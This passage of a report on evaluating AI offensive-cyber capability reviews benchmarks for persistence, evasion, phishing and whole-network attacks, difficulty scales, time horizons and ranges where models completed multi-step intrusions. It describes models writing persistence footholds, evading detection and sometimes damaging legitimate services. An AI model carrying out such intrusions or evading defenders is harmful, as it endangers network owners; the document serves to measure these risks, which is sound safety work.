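A single score of 86 (42.4%) would hide where the model failed. In 38 tasks, it wrote valid files but did not get the operating system to accept them. Chen and colleagues designed the benchmark around disruptions such as reboots, but only seven of the 98 footholds that worked at first failed to survive them. For this model, setting up the foothold was much harder than making it last. Another five tasks failed the final condition because the model had damaged or interfered with legitimate services, even though the foothold survived. On a real network, that kind of damage might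 lead an administrator to inspect the machine.

The choice of scaffold also affects the score. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool, the same model scored 44.8%, excluding 22 tasks that the tool's safety rules blocked in all three attempts. That is higher than its score with the standard scaffold, but if the blocked tasks count as failures, the score falls to 81 out of 203, or 39.9%, which is lower. Leaving them out makes sense for an evaluator who wants to measure the model's skill, but one who wants to know what a Codex CLI user could achieve should count them.

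Chen and colleagues also switched on ordinary security controls in 128 of the tasks. The five models they tested solved 7 to 17 of these (5.5% to 13.3%), compared with 27.6% to 42.4% of the full set without such controls. A model's score on undefended machines is therefore a poor predictor of how it would perform against a well-configured network.

Longer tasks can give credit for partial progress. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested four open models on ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. When a model failed a step, the evaluators gave it the correct result and let it continue. No model took over any machine, but on average the models completed 41% to 54% of the steps. This method reveals whether a model can do the steps that follow a failure. An attacker working alone would not get that help, so the partial score better describes a model working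 with a person who can do the missing steps.

### The gaps in 2025

Guo and colleagues looked for benchmarks that measured what AI could do at each stage of the attack chain. Outside the exploitation of flaws, they found that the benchmarks covered a limited range of risks, had limited measures of success and were not updated often. Coverage of delivery, installation and command and control was very limited, and most of the benchmarks that covered these stages used text questions. Their survey lists no measure of success for persistence (keeping access after a restart) or evasion.

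One likely reason is that software flaws are well suited to testing. Public databases list thousands of them, and a program can check whether a given input makes the software crash. Malware is harder to test. RedCode, one of the benchmarks in the survey, has models write malicious Python programs and judges them with VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Neither scan result is a good measure of success. Requiring a detection would fail a model that hides its malware well, and requiring no detection would let a harmless program pass.

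The survey found some tests of later stages that used real commands. SecCodePLT provides a network with preset paths and targets, where a model can attempt reconnaissance, initial access, command and control, and data collection. GPT-4o completed few of the attacks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the requests.

Guo and colleagues called on security researchers to build benchmarks for individual attack steps. Models would attack a variety of systems, and software would check the results. For the later stages, they suggest starting from existing training environments for human defenders, such as MITRE's Caldera, and adding the interfaces and tools that an AI agent needs. Researchers could then link the steps to test whole attacks. Guo and colleagues also want the benchmarks to include attacks without AI, so that evaluators can see what the AI adds, and to test people working with AI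 as well as AI alone. Experts would write the first examples, and automated methods would generate variations. Meta does something similar with 12 private exploitation tasks, each a template that can produce many variants with different memory layouts.

Progress on the later stages was slow. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (February 2026), Zhuo, Ding and colleagues still named command and control and exploit chaining (combining several flaws in one attack) as critical steps that no benchmark covered. They propose collecting real attacks that concentrate on different steps and writing a playbook for each step. Designers would then build simulated systems with everything the playbook requires, and make several versions of each. This would give later stages a supply of realistic cases like the one exploitation already gets from flaw databases.

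### Which stages the public benchmarks cover

Cybench and NYU CTF Bench consist of competition puzzles. Cybench has 40, in cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation and a mixed category. Three other benchmarks use real software. CVE-Bench has models exploit published flaws. CyberGym gives the model a whole software project without marking the vulnerable part, and the model must produce an input that triggers the flaw. BountyBench uses systems with documented bug bounties, rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. CyberSecEval 3 is a mixed suite that also includes tests of people working with a model's help.

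The table below puts weaponization and exploitation in one column because these tasks usually require the model to write an exploit and run it against the target. It counts gaining higher permissions and moving between machines as actions on objectives, though Guo and colleagues' division would put the permissions tasks under command and control. A dash means none of the papers discussed here describes tasks for that stage.

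| Benchmark | What the model works on | Reconnaissance | Weaponization and exploitation | Later or other stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 competition puzzles | – | Yes | Gaining permissions, in some puzzles |
| NYU CTF Bench | Competition puzzles | – | Yes | Gaining permissions, in some puzzles |
| CVE-Bench | Real software with published flaws | – | Yes | – |
| CyberGym | Whole software projects | – | Up to triggering the flaw | – |
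| BountyBench | Systems with documented bug bounties | – | Yes, and finding and repairing flaws | – |
| AutoPenBench | Penetration tests | In part | Yes | Some steps |
| CyberSecEval 3 | Text questions, coding tasks, tests with people | Text questions | In part | Mostly text questions |
| ExploitGym (2026) | 898 known flaws, each with an input that triggers it | – | Turning the input into an exploit | – |
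| *AgentCyberRange*, post-exploitation part (2026) | Networks of several machines, from a first foothold | Inside the network only | – | Actions on objectives |
| CyberPersistBench (2026) | 203 tasks on compromised machines | – | – | Installation |

The 2026 benchmarks fill part of the gap. The installation stage now has a large set of tasks with programmed checks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) covers the steps after a break-in, when the model has to explore the network, use stolen credentials, gain permissions and reach other machines. MHBench, which *Autonomous Adversary* describes, also tests multi-stage attacks across several machines.

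Delivery and command and control remain the stages these benchmarks cover least well. A model that moves from machine to machine on a range presumably needs some way to direct them, but none of these benchmarks reports how well it maintained that channel or whether a defender could have found it. Delivery is missing partly because many tasks start after it. Starting there makes later skills easier to measure, but it lets a model skip the step at which many real attackers fail.

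The number of benchmarks is also a poor measure of coverage. Six of the ten in the table deal mainly with puzzles or software flaws, so a developer who runs all six mostly tests the same part of the attack chain. Meta used Cybench and its own exploitation tasks for two of its three hands-on tests, and the Hack The Box machines for the third. It acknowledges that its tests underrepresented long, multi-stage attacks, cloud systems and behaviour in response to deception.

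Coverage also depends on which stage labels a designer uses. Zhuo and colleagues give writing and sending phishing emails as an example of reconnaissance, so under their labels a phishing benchmark would not cover the delivery stage.

### DeepMind's 50 withheld tasks

One private set comes closer to covering all seven stages. After their bottleneck survey, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 tasks from the library of Pattern Labs, a company that had kept them unpublished so that models could not train on them. Some tasks required the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single service or machine. Others tested evasion or required the model to reach a broader goal in a simulated network. The list of techniques includes several for command and control, such as hiding messages inside ordinary network traffic.

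In early 2025, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 tasks. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what happens when a small set of tasks is used to score several skills separately.

Rodriguez and colleagues report a percentage for each skill without the number of tasks behind it. If each task counts towards only one skill, only one set of counts fits all four percentages and adds up to 11 successes in 50 tasks. The paper allows a task to test more than one skill, so the counts in the third column are an inference. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates compatible with the result.

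| Skill | Reported success | Implied tasks solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding discovery and identification) | 40% | 6 of 15 | 16% to 68% |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 | 0% to 48% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 | 0% to 30% |

One more solved task would have doubled the score for reconnaissance or exploitation. A figure like 11.11% represents a single success, so its decimal places overstate its precision. Only the gap between operational security and exploitation is larger than chance would easily produce, and that result is borderline.

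That gap might not reflect the skills themselves. The paper doesn't break down difficulty by skill, so the operational security tasks may have been easier. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest another explanation, that these tasks depended less on typing long sequences of commands without error. If so, the score partly reflects how much exact typing a task requires. They nevertheless conclude that the model could be moderately effective at helping attackers stay undetected, but about six solved tasks is weak evidence for that.

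The model could send up to 30 commands per task, one at a time. It often used wrong options or invented parameters, and it sometimes got stuck trying small variations of a failed idea. Each mistake used up a command, so the limit penalised multi-step tasks most. A task that needs 20 correct commands leaves room for ten mistakes, while one that needs five leaves room for 25.

A limit is still necessary, because no evaluator can let a failing model run forever. Meta allowed 15 minutes per attempt and ten attempts per task. It explains that successful attempts usually finished well before then, with almost no further successes beyond that point. Rodriguez and colleagues report no similar check for their limit of 30 commands. Without one, readers can't tell how many of the 39 unsolved tasks were too hard for the model and how many it failed only because it ran out of commands.

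### Deceiving people

Delivery often means getting someone to open a file or give away a password, and a program can't check whether an email would have fooled its reader. Rodriguez and colleagues include phishing among their seven attack types, but none of the four delivery techniques they list for their tasks consists of writing to a person.

This gap is serious because criminals already use AI most for deception. Guo and colleagues found that most AI-driven attacks on computer systems were still research demonstrations, while AI-driven attacks on people were already widespread. In one Hong Kong case, criminals stole $25 million by using AI to impersonate a company's chief financial officer on a video call.

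The usual substitute is to have a second model grade the text. This is cheap and makes it possible to compare thousands of emails, but the grades may not match how people would respond. The model may give a polished letter a higher grade than two careless lines from a familiar name, even though a busy employee would be more likely to answer the latter.

A designer can also have a model play the employee and hold a made-up password. A program can then check whether the password appears in the conversation, which gives the test a clear result. But a model may give in to tricks that would make a person suspicious, or refuse a request that an employee would grant out of politeness. The result is useful only if someone has compared the simulated employees with real ones.

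Experiments on people avoid this problem. According to Guo and colleagues, studies from 2023 to mid-2024 found AI-written phishing less effective than human-written phishing, while later work found that fully automated phishing could match human experts. Such experiments can detect changes in what AI can do, but they require participants, consent and time, so a developer can't easily repeat them for every new model. People who know they are in a study may be more alert than usual, and hiding its purpose raises ethical problems.

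In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose breaking phishing into variables that researchers can measure and then recombine into an estimate of risk. They discuss how AI affects how realistic messages are, how well they fit the recipient, the technical infrastructure behind a campaign and the number of messages sent. A program can check some of this, for example whether the personal details in an email are correct or how many different messages a model produces for $100, but human readers are still needed to judge realism.

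A developer could run the automatic checks on every model and run experiments with people only when a model scores much higher on those checks than its predecessors. But a new model might write more persuasive messages without getting more details right, and the automatic checks would miss that improvement. Running a small experiment with people at regular intervals, whatever the automatic scores, would reduce this risk.

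## Grading tasks by difficulty

A model that solves 20 tasks a student could finish in ten minutes is less worrying than one that solves 20 tasks that would take a specialist a week, but both get the same score if a benchmark only counts solved tasks. Designers therefore need to grade each task's difficulty. They can ask experts to label the tasks, record how quickly people solved them in a competition, measure or estimate how long an expert would need, or predict the difficulty from features of the target.

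### Expert labels

Rodriguez and colleagues graded the difficulty of DeepMind's 50 tasks using expert judgement, calibrated against public tasks. Strawman tasks only check that the model can follow basic instructions. Easy tasks involve a common vulnerability in a new setting, and a practitioner with limited experience could solve them. Medium tasks take several steps, such as combining exploits. Hard tasks require several insights and a difficult implementation, and challenge even experienced practitioners.

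| Level | Tasks Gemini 2.0 Flash solved | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman | 2 of 2 | 100% | 16% to 100% |
| Easy | 4 of 8 | 50% | 16% to 84% |
| Medium | 4 of 28 | 14% | 4% to 33% |
| Hard | 1 of 12 | 8% | 0% to 38% |

The success rate falls with each increase in difficulty, as it should if the labels are right. But if one more Hard task had been solved, the success rate would have been higher on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, so the results can't confirm that those two levels differ in difficulty.

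The definitions also mix different kinds of difficulty. A task is Medium if it takes many steps and Hard if it requires insight, but a long routine job has little in common with a short puzzle that depends on one obscure idea. The 30-command limit adds to the problem because the labels don't account for it.

Difficulty labels are easy to assign, and experts can apply them to any stage of an attack. Their main weakness is that they have no unit. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports that success on the hard tier of one of the company's test suites rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. The models clearly improved, but a reader can't tell from the label alone whether a "hard" task takes a day of expert work or a month.

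### The fastest team in a competition

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) grades its 40 puzzles by first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve each one. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Some other collections use points that the organisers set before the competition, which are forecasts of difficulty rather than measurements.

The eight models in the original test are long out of date, but their results are good evidence for the scale, because human speed predicted fairly well which puzzles the models would fail to solve. Without hints, 73% of the puzzles with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes were solved by at least one model, and no model solved a puzzle with a longer time.

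Grading tasks by first solve time assumes that the fastest team is a fair reference, but that team's speed depends on who entered. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that more than 8,000 teams registered for one competition in March 2025. The fastest of several thousand teams will usually beat the fastest of fifty on the same puzzle, so a puzzle first solved in 50 minutes at a large event may be harder than one first solved in 60 minutes at a small event. Cybench draws on four competitions, and Zhang and colleagues caution against comparing times between them. The 2025 study used the times of the top 1% of teams, which depend less on a single exceptional team.

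Competition time also differs from working time. Five people who work on a puzzle for an hour may put in five hours of work. A team may also leave a puzzle until it has finished others, so the clock can run while nobody works on it. Competitions rarely include tasks such as keeping a foothold for weeks, so graders can't use this method for much of the attack chain.

### From working time to a time horizon

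To grade other kinds of task, evaluators can time experts directly. People outside the field understand hours and minutes, and working time puts tasks from different collections on one scale. It is also the basis of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

METR, a research non-profit, set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Each task gets a time *t*, the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. (If one expert needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.) The evaluators then record whether the model succeeded at each task and fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which the probability of success *p* falls as the logarithm of *t* rises:

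*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

The fit gives two numbers for each model, *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. This is easier to see in terms of the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × log₂(*h*/*t*)

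Each time the task doubles in length, the logarithm of the odds of success falls by *β*. For example, a hypothetical model might have a 50% horizon of eight hours and a *β* of ln 2 (about 0.69), so that halving the task's length doubles the odds. Its odds are then 1 to 1 at eight hours, 2 to 1 at four hours and 4 to 1 at two hours. Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a success rate of 80%, so the model's 80% horizon is two hours.

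| Expert time for the task | Odds of success | Success rate (invented model) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 32 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

A developer could truthfully report this model's horizon as eight hours, at 50% success, or two hours, at 80%. Which figure matters more depends on the attack. A criminal who can retry unnoticed after each failure may need only a 50% chance of success. An intruder whose first mistake would alert the defenders needs much better odds, and this model's 99% horizon is under five minutes. The gap between horizons depends on the slope, *β*. If the slope were twice as steep, the 80% horizon would be four hours, so converting one horizon into another requires knowing *β*.

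The method leaves out people who tried a task and gave up. If three experts attempt a task and only the quickest finishes, the task is graded on that person's time alone, which makes it look easier than it is. This is more likely to affect the longest tasks, because more people fail them.

### AISI's doubling times

AISI has applied the method to a suite of self-contained cyber tasks, which test skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses the 80% horizon with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task as its main measure. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. This low budget understates what the models can do but keeps the results comparable over time.

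In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is about 2.8-fold growth a year. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then had horizons well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The two models' horizons are also very uncertain because both solved nearly all of the suite's longest tasks.

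The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI, which in December 2026 called progress since April "striking" and said it had found no evidence of a slowdown. The statement accompanied results from a cyber range. AISI calculates its time horizons only from its self-contained tasks, so the range results don't update the figure of 4.7 months.

The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The human times are less reliable, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have attempted those.

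Other groups have similar difficulties. *extending cyber task horizons* (2025) revisits a June 2025 study that found a doubling time of about 5 months and a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models, and lists the study's weaknesses, such as allowing each model only one attempt per task. A larger study by the firm Lyptus Research involved ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that it found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and a 50% horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Even in this study, the professionals' times cover only 36 of the 127 tasks in one set of short command-line tasks, according to *Think Fast* (2026).

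The two studies evidently measured different things, so their time horizons shouldn't go on the same chart. A rise from six minutes in June 2025 to three hours for models released the following February would mean almost five doublings in eight months. At either study's own pace, that would have taken about two years or more.

The doubling times agree much better, and they are also more trustworthy because some errors in the human times don't affect them. If a team overestimates every human time by a factor of three, every horizon comes out three times too long, but the doubling time stays the same. This holds only if the factor is the same for short and long tasks. If experts overestimate long tasks more than short ones, newer models will appear to improve faster than they do, because they are the ones that solve the long tasks.

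### Tasks that are hard for people and easy for models

AISI warns that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, while they easily complete others that people find hard. A person who meets an unfamiliar file format may spend an afternoon with its documentation, while a model may know the format from training or read the documentation in seconds. Searching thousands of lines of code for one odd function can also take a person much longer than a model. Grading such tasks by how long they take people therefore overstates their difficulty for models.

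Human solve times can also understate how hard a task is for a model when the task depends on something people do without thinking. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, models typed into a live terminal and had to end each command with a newline, the equivalent of pressing Enter. On one puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-4o left out the newline, took eight more of its 15 commands to correct the mistake, and then made it again.

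The scaffold can also change which tasks are hard. The puzzle with the longest first solve time, almost 25 hours, was hard for human teams because of its cryptography. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed with the standard scaffold because it could not connect to the puzzle's server, which it could do with the live terminal.

Even in METR's own data, duration doesn't fully explain how hard a task is for models. The logistic curve fits the data fairly well overall, but success drops abruptly between a collection of tasks that take people less than a minute and another whose tasks take longer. Something besides duration probably made the second collection harder for the models.

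How useful human working time is as a measure of difficulty depends on what the scale is for. An evaluator who wants to know how much expert labour a model could replace needs to know how long the tasks take people, even if they are easy for the model. Those times can be used directly in cost estimates for each stage of an attack. An evaluator who wants to predict which unsolved tasks the next model will solve has less reason to rely on them.

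### FrontierCyber's open targets

All three of these methods are easier to use when somebody knows a solution. When designers plant a path, they can walk through it, label it or time an expert on it. An open target may have no path, and an expert could search for months and find nothing. Designers can then only predict difficulty from what is visible from the outside.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes the most developed attempt. The benchmark uses real phones, routers and widely used software such as databases, with no planted flaws, and keeps their real-world defences where possible. Irregular had earlier built SOLVE, a scoring system that leading AI developers have used to grade vulnerability research and exploit-writing tasks, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*.

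Each challenge has three fixed parts. The environment is the system under attack. The objective is a concrete result, such as reading a protected file or keeping access after a reboot. The configuration sets the model's starting position, tools, information and budget. In one phone challenge, the model controls an app with no special permissions and has to copy a file from the Downloads folder. In another, it can only send the phone a text message. In every challenge, a hidden value becomes readable only when the model reaches the objective, so a program can confirm success even if the model takes a route nobody foresaw.

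Some challenges deliberately use old software versions with known flaws to test whether a model can turn one into a working attack. Irregular marks these separately from the challenges that test discovery.

Before any model runs, Irregular gives every challenge a difficulty score and places it in one of four bands: Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. The score reflects features of the code, including its programming language, readability, complexity and exposure to attackers. It also reflects how closely researchers have already examined the software and how often they have found flaws in it. The score also depends on the access the model starts with, the interfaces it can use, the number of flaws it will probably have to combine, and the strength of the defences it faces. For a phone, Irregular scores the most similar ordinary software, such as a browser, and multiplies that score by factors for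 the attack's entry point, its objective and the device's settings. Irregular has not published the weights, but has promised a fuller report on the method.

A model may find a real flaw and still miss the objective. To detect such partial progress, Irregular plants markers in places the model shouldn't be able to reach. For example, a phone's browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has almost certainly obtained information from outside the browser. Experts review these partial results and credit them separately, with help from a scoring model calibrated against their grades. The markers only reveal progress along routes that Irregular thought to mark, so a model that fails without finding any markers may still have made progress.

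Difficulty on a real system also changes over time. Once a flaw becomes public, finding it no longer takes any research, and once the maker fixes it, that route no longer works. Irregular therefore saves dated snapshots of the challenges, software versions, settings and scoring rules. Runs from different months still aren't comparable, because public knowledge about the software in a snapshot grows, so a model tested in September may have an easier time than one tested in June. Irregular requires that two models be tested on the same snapshot at the same time.

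### The Hard band above the Medium band

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (15%).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra also found several zero-day vulnerabilities that Sol had missed. One let an attacker with network access run code on a widely used database server. Another was in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage from such flaws. An attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox in an ordinary browser.

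Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which shouldn't happen if the bands are in the right order. Sol's results are nearly flat across the first three bands, so the difficulty predictions were almost useless for telling which of those challenges it would solve. Astra's results on the Easy band clearly differ from its results on the next two.

Chance could explain the reversal between Medium and Hard. Irregular doesn't publish the number of challenges in each band, but even if Medium and Hard split all the challenges evenly, with 113 each, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them would be about 12 percentage points. That is larger than Astra's gap of nine points and Sol's of two. The reversal appears in both models, but this is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because both faced the same challenges. A few Hard challenges that were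 easier than predicted would have helped both of them.

The true margin of error is probably wider, because the suite pairs the same systems with different objectives. Exploiting one database flaw might solve several challenges, in which case the 226 challenges provide less evidence than 226 independent ones would.

The reversal could also be real. A program looks hard after years of scrutiny because people have already found the flaws they tend to find, but a model may search in places they neglected. It is also impossible to tell from features of the code whether it contains a findable flaw. If many challenges in the Medium band lack one, the band's success rate will be low however skilled the model is. The bands could also differ in their share of challenges based on known flaws. Results for the discovery challenges alone would help to settle this.

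The zeros in the Elite band are also weaker evidence than they look. Sol solved 34 challenges and no more than about 17% of any band, so the first three bands together must contain roughly 200 challenges, which leaves at most about 30 for Elite. This assumes that the percentages and the totals count solved challenges in the same way. Failing all of 30 challenges is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%, and the limit would be higher with fewer challenges.

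Irregular defines a model's capability as the highest difficulty level it can reach. By that definition the two models are equal, since both solved Hard challenges and neither solved an Elite one, although Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges in total. Problems with the difficulty levels don't affect the comparison of totals, but that comparison does depend on the two models having run at the same time. Irregular states that both were tested on the same snapshot but gives no dates.

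Irregular also worked with OpenAI on the evaluation and thanked the company for its commitment to testing, so outsiders have a reason to want confirmation. AISI provided some in December 2026, when it announced that Astra had solved a hardened cyber range in every completed run and Sol had failed every time (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). This supports the ranking of the two models but doesn't test the bands.

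### Checking a difficulty scale against results

A designer can also work in the opposite direction and infer difficulty from the results. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *b*, and estimates both from the record of who solved what:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The curve has the same shape as the one for time horizons, but it doesn't use human completion times. The number *a* describes how well a task separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is close to zero, strong and weak models do about equally well, and the task may be broken.

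*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) compared difficulties of this kind with human working times on METR's 170 tasks. The inferred difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.3 times as much human working time. The agreement is close, but it is easier to reach when tasks vary this widely, from single steps on a computer to research problems rated at eight hours. None of the three collections is specifically about cyberattacks.

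Inferred difficulty shouldn't replace the human scale, because it doesn't measure how much work an AI system would save a human attacker. It is more useful as a check on that scale.

1. Before any model runs, write down the expected order of the levels and, if possible, the success rate expected at each one.
2. Give every task to several models of different ability, including older ones, with the same scaffold and token budget. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page provides a complete grid of this kind, with 8 models and 40 tasks. Set aside tasks that no model solves. They are too hard for these models or impossible, and the results can't show which.
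3. Compare the success rates of neighbouring levels, with the number of tasks and the margin of error. Merge levels that the results can't separate. A true drop from 50% to 14% takes about 30 tasks per level to detect reliably, while a drop from 39% to 30% takes more than 400. Most benchmarks can therefore support only a few widely spaced levels.
4. Infer each task's difficulty from the results and plot it against the original grade. Do this separately for each stage of the attack chain, because a scale that works for exploitation may fail for evasion.
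5. Read the full records for the tasks that are furthest out of place. If the task is broken, has an unintended shortcut or trips up the scaffold, repair it. If people and models really do differ on it, leave the grade alone and report the difference.
6. Test the revised scale on a model whose results played no part in the revision. If a designer moves tasks between levels until the results look right and then checks the order against the same results, the scale will pass even if its predictions are worthless.

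## Testing a whole attack instead of its parts

A benchmark can have well-graded tasks for every stage of an attack and still not show whether a model can carry out the attack from start to finish. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has a 95% chance of getting through each one. If the result of one step doesn't change the chances at the next, the model has about a 19% chance (0.95^32) of completing the attack. At 99% per step, the chance is 72%.

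| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

If evaluators tested single steps, a model that succeeds 95% of the time would look almost equal to one that succeeds 99% of the time, and they would need about 280 attempts per model to tell the two apart reliably. The same models would complete the whole attack 19% and 72% of the time, a difference that about 13 runs per model would reveal.

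### Why the steps are not independent

Multiplying the success rates is only a starting point, because the steps of a real attack affect one another and AI agents usually get several tries at a step. A hypothetical model that gets a step right on 60% of its tries would complete all 32 steps about once in 13 million runs if it had one try at each. It would succeed in 12% of runs with three tries per step, 44% with four, and 72% with five. But retrying helps only if the tries differ. A model that fails because it can't handle a certain login system will probably fail the fifth time too, and on a real network each failed try may set off an alert or lock an account.

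Early mistakes also affect later steps. A model that wrongly records a machine as the file server may spend hours attacking it, and a model that crashes a service may close off its only route. Tests that start every step from a clean state, as CyberPersistBench does for installation, leave the effects of such mistakes out of the score. Early success can affect later steps too, since finding an administrator's password may make several of them trivial.

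A single hard step can stop most runs. If a model always passes 31 steps but passes the remaining one only 20% of the time, it averages 97.5% per step and completes 20% of its runs. A model that passes each step 97.5% of the time would complete 44%.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose a model finds a good plan in half of its runs and then passes every step, while in the other half it passes each step 90% of the time. Its average per step is 95%, and multiplying that average across the steps gives an overall success rate of 19%, but the model actually completes 52% of its runs. A 95% success rate at every step can produce any overall rate from 0% to 95%, depending on whether the failures fall in the same few runs or are spread over all of them. This is a good reason to distrust estimates made by multiplying stage probabilities, such as the 8.4% in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

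### Scenarios that combine single skills

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a private benchmark for measuring what single tasks leave out. Irregular starts from a real incident and maps the decisions the attackers faced as an attack tree, a diagram that branches at every choice and records the conditions each step requires. It then builds a new network where an attacker would face similar choices. Irregular can test a model on a single task, a sequence along one branch, or a full campaign with several possible routes.

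The networks contain internal wikis, badly configured old systems and monitoring tools that respond to the intruder. Simulated employees are more or less suspicious depending on their jobs, and in some scenarios the model has to pick out login details from a recorded meeting. Irregular records how models fail as well as how often. Some models choose the wrong branch or persist in a dead end, and others lose track of the situation and act as if the network were in a different state.

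Irregular ran these scenarios and a set of 22 single tasks on the two OpenAI models that it compared on FrontierCyber.

| Average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Whole scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Success on whole scenarios more than doubled, while success on single tasks rose by at most 15 percentage points. Modest gains at each step could be enough to produce this pattern, because an attack succeeds only if every step does. In an attack of ten independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 88% to 95% raises the success rate of the whole attack from 28% to 60%.

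Astra still failed about 41% of the time, and multiplying success rates on the separate tasks doesn't explain why. If the network and exploitation tasks covered everything the scenarios require, a model with a perfect score on them would complete every scenario. Weak evasion may account for some of the failures, because Astra passed only about half of the evasion tasks and the scenario networks include monitoring. Poor planning may account for others. Irregular doesn't break down the failures by cause, so the results don't show whether either explanation is right.

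If a model does well on the parts of an attack but fails at the whole, its scores on the parts overstate the risk. Irregular's conclusion therefore doesn't follow when it argues that tests of single tasks hide failures to combine skills and "therefore underestimate operational risk". Such tests would understate the risk if the model could recover from failed steps or find ways around them, which single tasks don't let it do.

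Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. If each scenario had the same number of attempts, it succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts at those nine. With only ten scenarios, one unusually easy or hard case can shift the average success rate by up to ten percentage points. The benchmark also doesn't yet fully cover groups of AI agents working together, although Irregular has since pointed to a case in which a swarm of agents sustained an intrusion for several days.

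### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI tests whole attacks on cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections. Its designers built in a 32-step attack path, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates the path would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

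AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. The model finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial equipment, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. In tests of whole attacks, an early obstacle often prevents evaluators from learning anything about the later stages. Tests of single stages remain useful for that reason.

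AISI reported in May that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development, completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the models received feedback on whether they had completed the whole task, but not on partial progress. A model on step 11, like a real intruder, had no confirmation that it was on the right route. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the budget limit, so it may have failed some runs only because they ended too early.

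McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at many budgets instead of one. Results at high budgets indicate what a well-funded group could achieve, and results at low budgets show what people with little money could do. But even the full budget isn't very expensive. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

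### What ten runs can establish

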